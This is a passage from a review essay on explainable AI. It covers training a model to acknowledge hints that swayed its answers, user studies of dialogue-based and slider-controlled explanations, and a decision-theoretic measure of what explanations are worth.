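$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

A simulator that never flags a hint raises no false alarms but scores zero. For the model gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Simply instructing another model to explain itself faithfully achieved much less.

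The gains were far smaller when the simulator had to predict answers to a related question instead of the same question without its hint. On the set about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by about two points. On two of the four sets, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning, so the explanations hadn't improved. Training also helped little with hints that argue against an answer, where one model's score rose from 53% to 57%.

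In another version of the experiment, the hint appeared only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it, without being told which of several hints would appear. If its reasoning discussed a note giving away the answer and the second question quoted a professor instead, the reasoning didn't help the simulator. This conflict has a more ordinary source than the one in the alien experiment. An explanation has limited space, so discussing one possible change leaves less room for others.

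Hase and Potts did not test a control task, and they used language models rather than people as simulators. An experiment would have to confirm it, but when a hint has changed the answer, the same sentence would probably help with both prediction and control, because a user who learns that her stated opinion decided the answer also knows what to delete from the question.

Training also changed the model's behaviour somewhat. The cases with extra weight were mostly ones in which the model had followed a hint, so training on them encouraged it to follow hints as well as to admit their influence. With too much weight, hints could sway the model more often than before. An engineer who wants a model that ignores such hints would then be worse off, even though its explanations had become more informative. The researchers could avoid this by choosing a lower weight, which in some cases both improved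 detection and reduced the influence of hints.

Optimised explanations can also help some readers and hinder others. *Would this change your answer?* reports that training two models to explain their own odd behaviour didn't consistently help simulators predict it. Of the five simulators, the weak ones predicted better with the new explanations and the strong ones predicted worse. A test for a conflict between prediction and control therefore has to use the same kind of reader for both tasks, because otherwise the effect of changing readers could be mistaken for a conflict.

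### Letting people ask for what they need

If one explanation can't cover everything, a system could offer several and let each person choose. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They recruited 200 people, most with little or moderate knowledge of machine learning, and analysed the answers of 107.

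Both groups had access to the same explanations, including the most important features identified by LIME, changes that would reverse the prediction, conditions that would keep it the same, and the effect of changing one feature alone. One group received them in a single report. The other group chose questions from a list for a chatbot to answer, such as which attributes would have to change to switch the prediction. Participants then predicted the model's output for ten cases without explanations.

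The group that asked questions predicted the model better (p = 0.004). Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from that group would do better than a randomly chosen person from the other about 65% of the time. The two groups had done about equally well before the explanations, and they didn't differ afterwards in how well they thought they understood the model. The researchers excluded nearly half of the recruits, partly for inattention, but the remaining groups were almost the same size.

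The best predictors asked more often than the worst what would happen if a single feature changed, and people who asked more questions about particular features tended to predict better (a correlation of 0.51). An applicant who wants a different decision would ask the same questions. We would expect the opposite if the two purposes conflicted, although more diligent people may just have asked more questions. Both the best and the worst predictors rated the answers to these questions the least useful. The study didn't ask people to change anything, so we can't tell from it whether the dialogue would have helped with control.

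In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave people influence over how the system generated its explanations. They point out that in many earlier comparisons, interactive systems also let people get more information than fixed ones did, so the extra information may have been what helped. In one study they cite, interactive explanations improved understanding, but people also spent longer on them.

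They therefore gave 64 students half an hour each with the same model, whose features were labelled only with letters. The students chose from ten cases and could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked for each. One group got counterfactuals generated with fixed settings. For another, the system randomly varied which features it prioritised changing. The third group set these priorities with sliders and could exclude features.

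| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The sliders made the task more demanding and frustrating. To test their understanding, participants answered questions about which features mattered, how the model would classify new cases, and which of three changes would be most likely to reverse a classification. The last type comes close to control, because people had to choose a change, if only from a short list. The groups didn't differ significantly on any type of question. With about 21 people in each group and high scores in all of them, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that control over the explanation improves either prediction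 or the choice of an action.

The two studies are compatible. Clicking on a question takes almost no effort, and the question shows what the answer will be about. But to use a slider well, a person needs some idea of how the model works and has to learn what the slider does. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people excluded features mainly to simplify the task.

Few studies of interactive systems have measured what people achieve with them, and the results are mixed. Kölmel and colleagues cite one in which people with interactive explanations did no better than the AI alone, although they found some of the AI's help more useful. In another, people performed better in a game when they could directly steer an algorithm. This shows a benefit of having control, but not that an explanation made the control more effective.

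### Valuing an explanation by its use

Comparing prediction with control also requires a way to measure how much an explanation is worth for each. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose describing each use as a decision, with a set of possible actions, an unknown fact, and a score for each combination of the two. The value of a piece of information *V* is how much it could raise the expected score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the best action:

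$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* the unknown fact, *u* the score, and *v* what the information turns out to be. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Without more information, the doctor should never perform a biopsy, and scores 0.5. With a perfect scan, she would biopsy only the patients with the disease and score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, so the scan is worth 0.15. Using real hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimate that all the information about a patient, including X-rays, is worth about 0.12.

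They then prove that explanations can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's output. A program calculates the explanation from those two things, so the explanation adds no information about the patient. Explanations can help people only because people can't extract all the information in an X-ray themselves.

The proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the input and the output. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know about a patient. But an engineer may not know which of several faults a model has, and two models can give the same output for different internal reasons. Even an ideal engineer can then learn something new from an explanation of the model's internal activity.

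Guo and colleagues rely on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if one explanation contains all the information in another, an ideal decision-maker can do at least as well with the first in every task. Adding a list of possible changes to an explanation therefore can't make an ideal reader worse at predicting the model. An explanation improved for one purpose can get worse for another only if it loses information, as when a robust explanation drops the oscillations, or if its readers have trouble using all the information it contains.

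Researchers can measure how much an explanation helps people by giving it to a random half of them and comparing the two groups' average scores. This resembles Harding and colleagues' measure of an explanation's goodness, but uses real people's decisions instead of an imagined listener's. Guo and colleagues also estimate how much useful information people's own decisions don't yet reflect, which shows in advance whether an explanation could add anything.

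They applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations of beer and book reviews hadn't clearly improved people's accuracy, and they turned out to contain almost no useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. A small pilot without explanations could have revealed this. In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points and random highlights raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error, so much of the gain may not have come from what the highlights showed about the model.

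A third demonstration is closer to an engineer's problem. Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. They then asked a language model, standing in for a person, to judge which of the two had produced a given set of autoencoder features. The three most important features contained nearly all the information that an ideal judge could use, yet the language model gained about two points of accuracy from three features and four points from five, so its ability to use the features was limiting it. The same could happen to a human engineer, but the study did not test any engineers.
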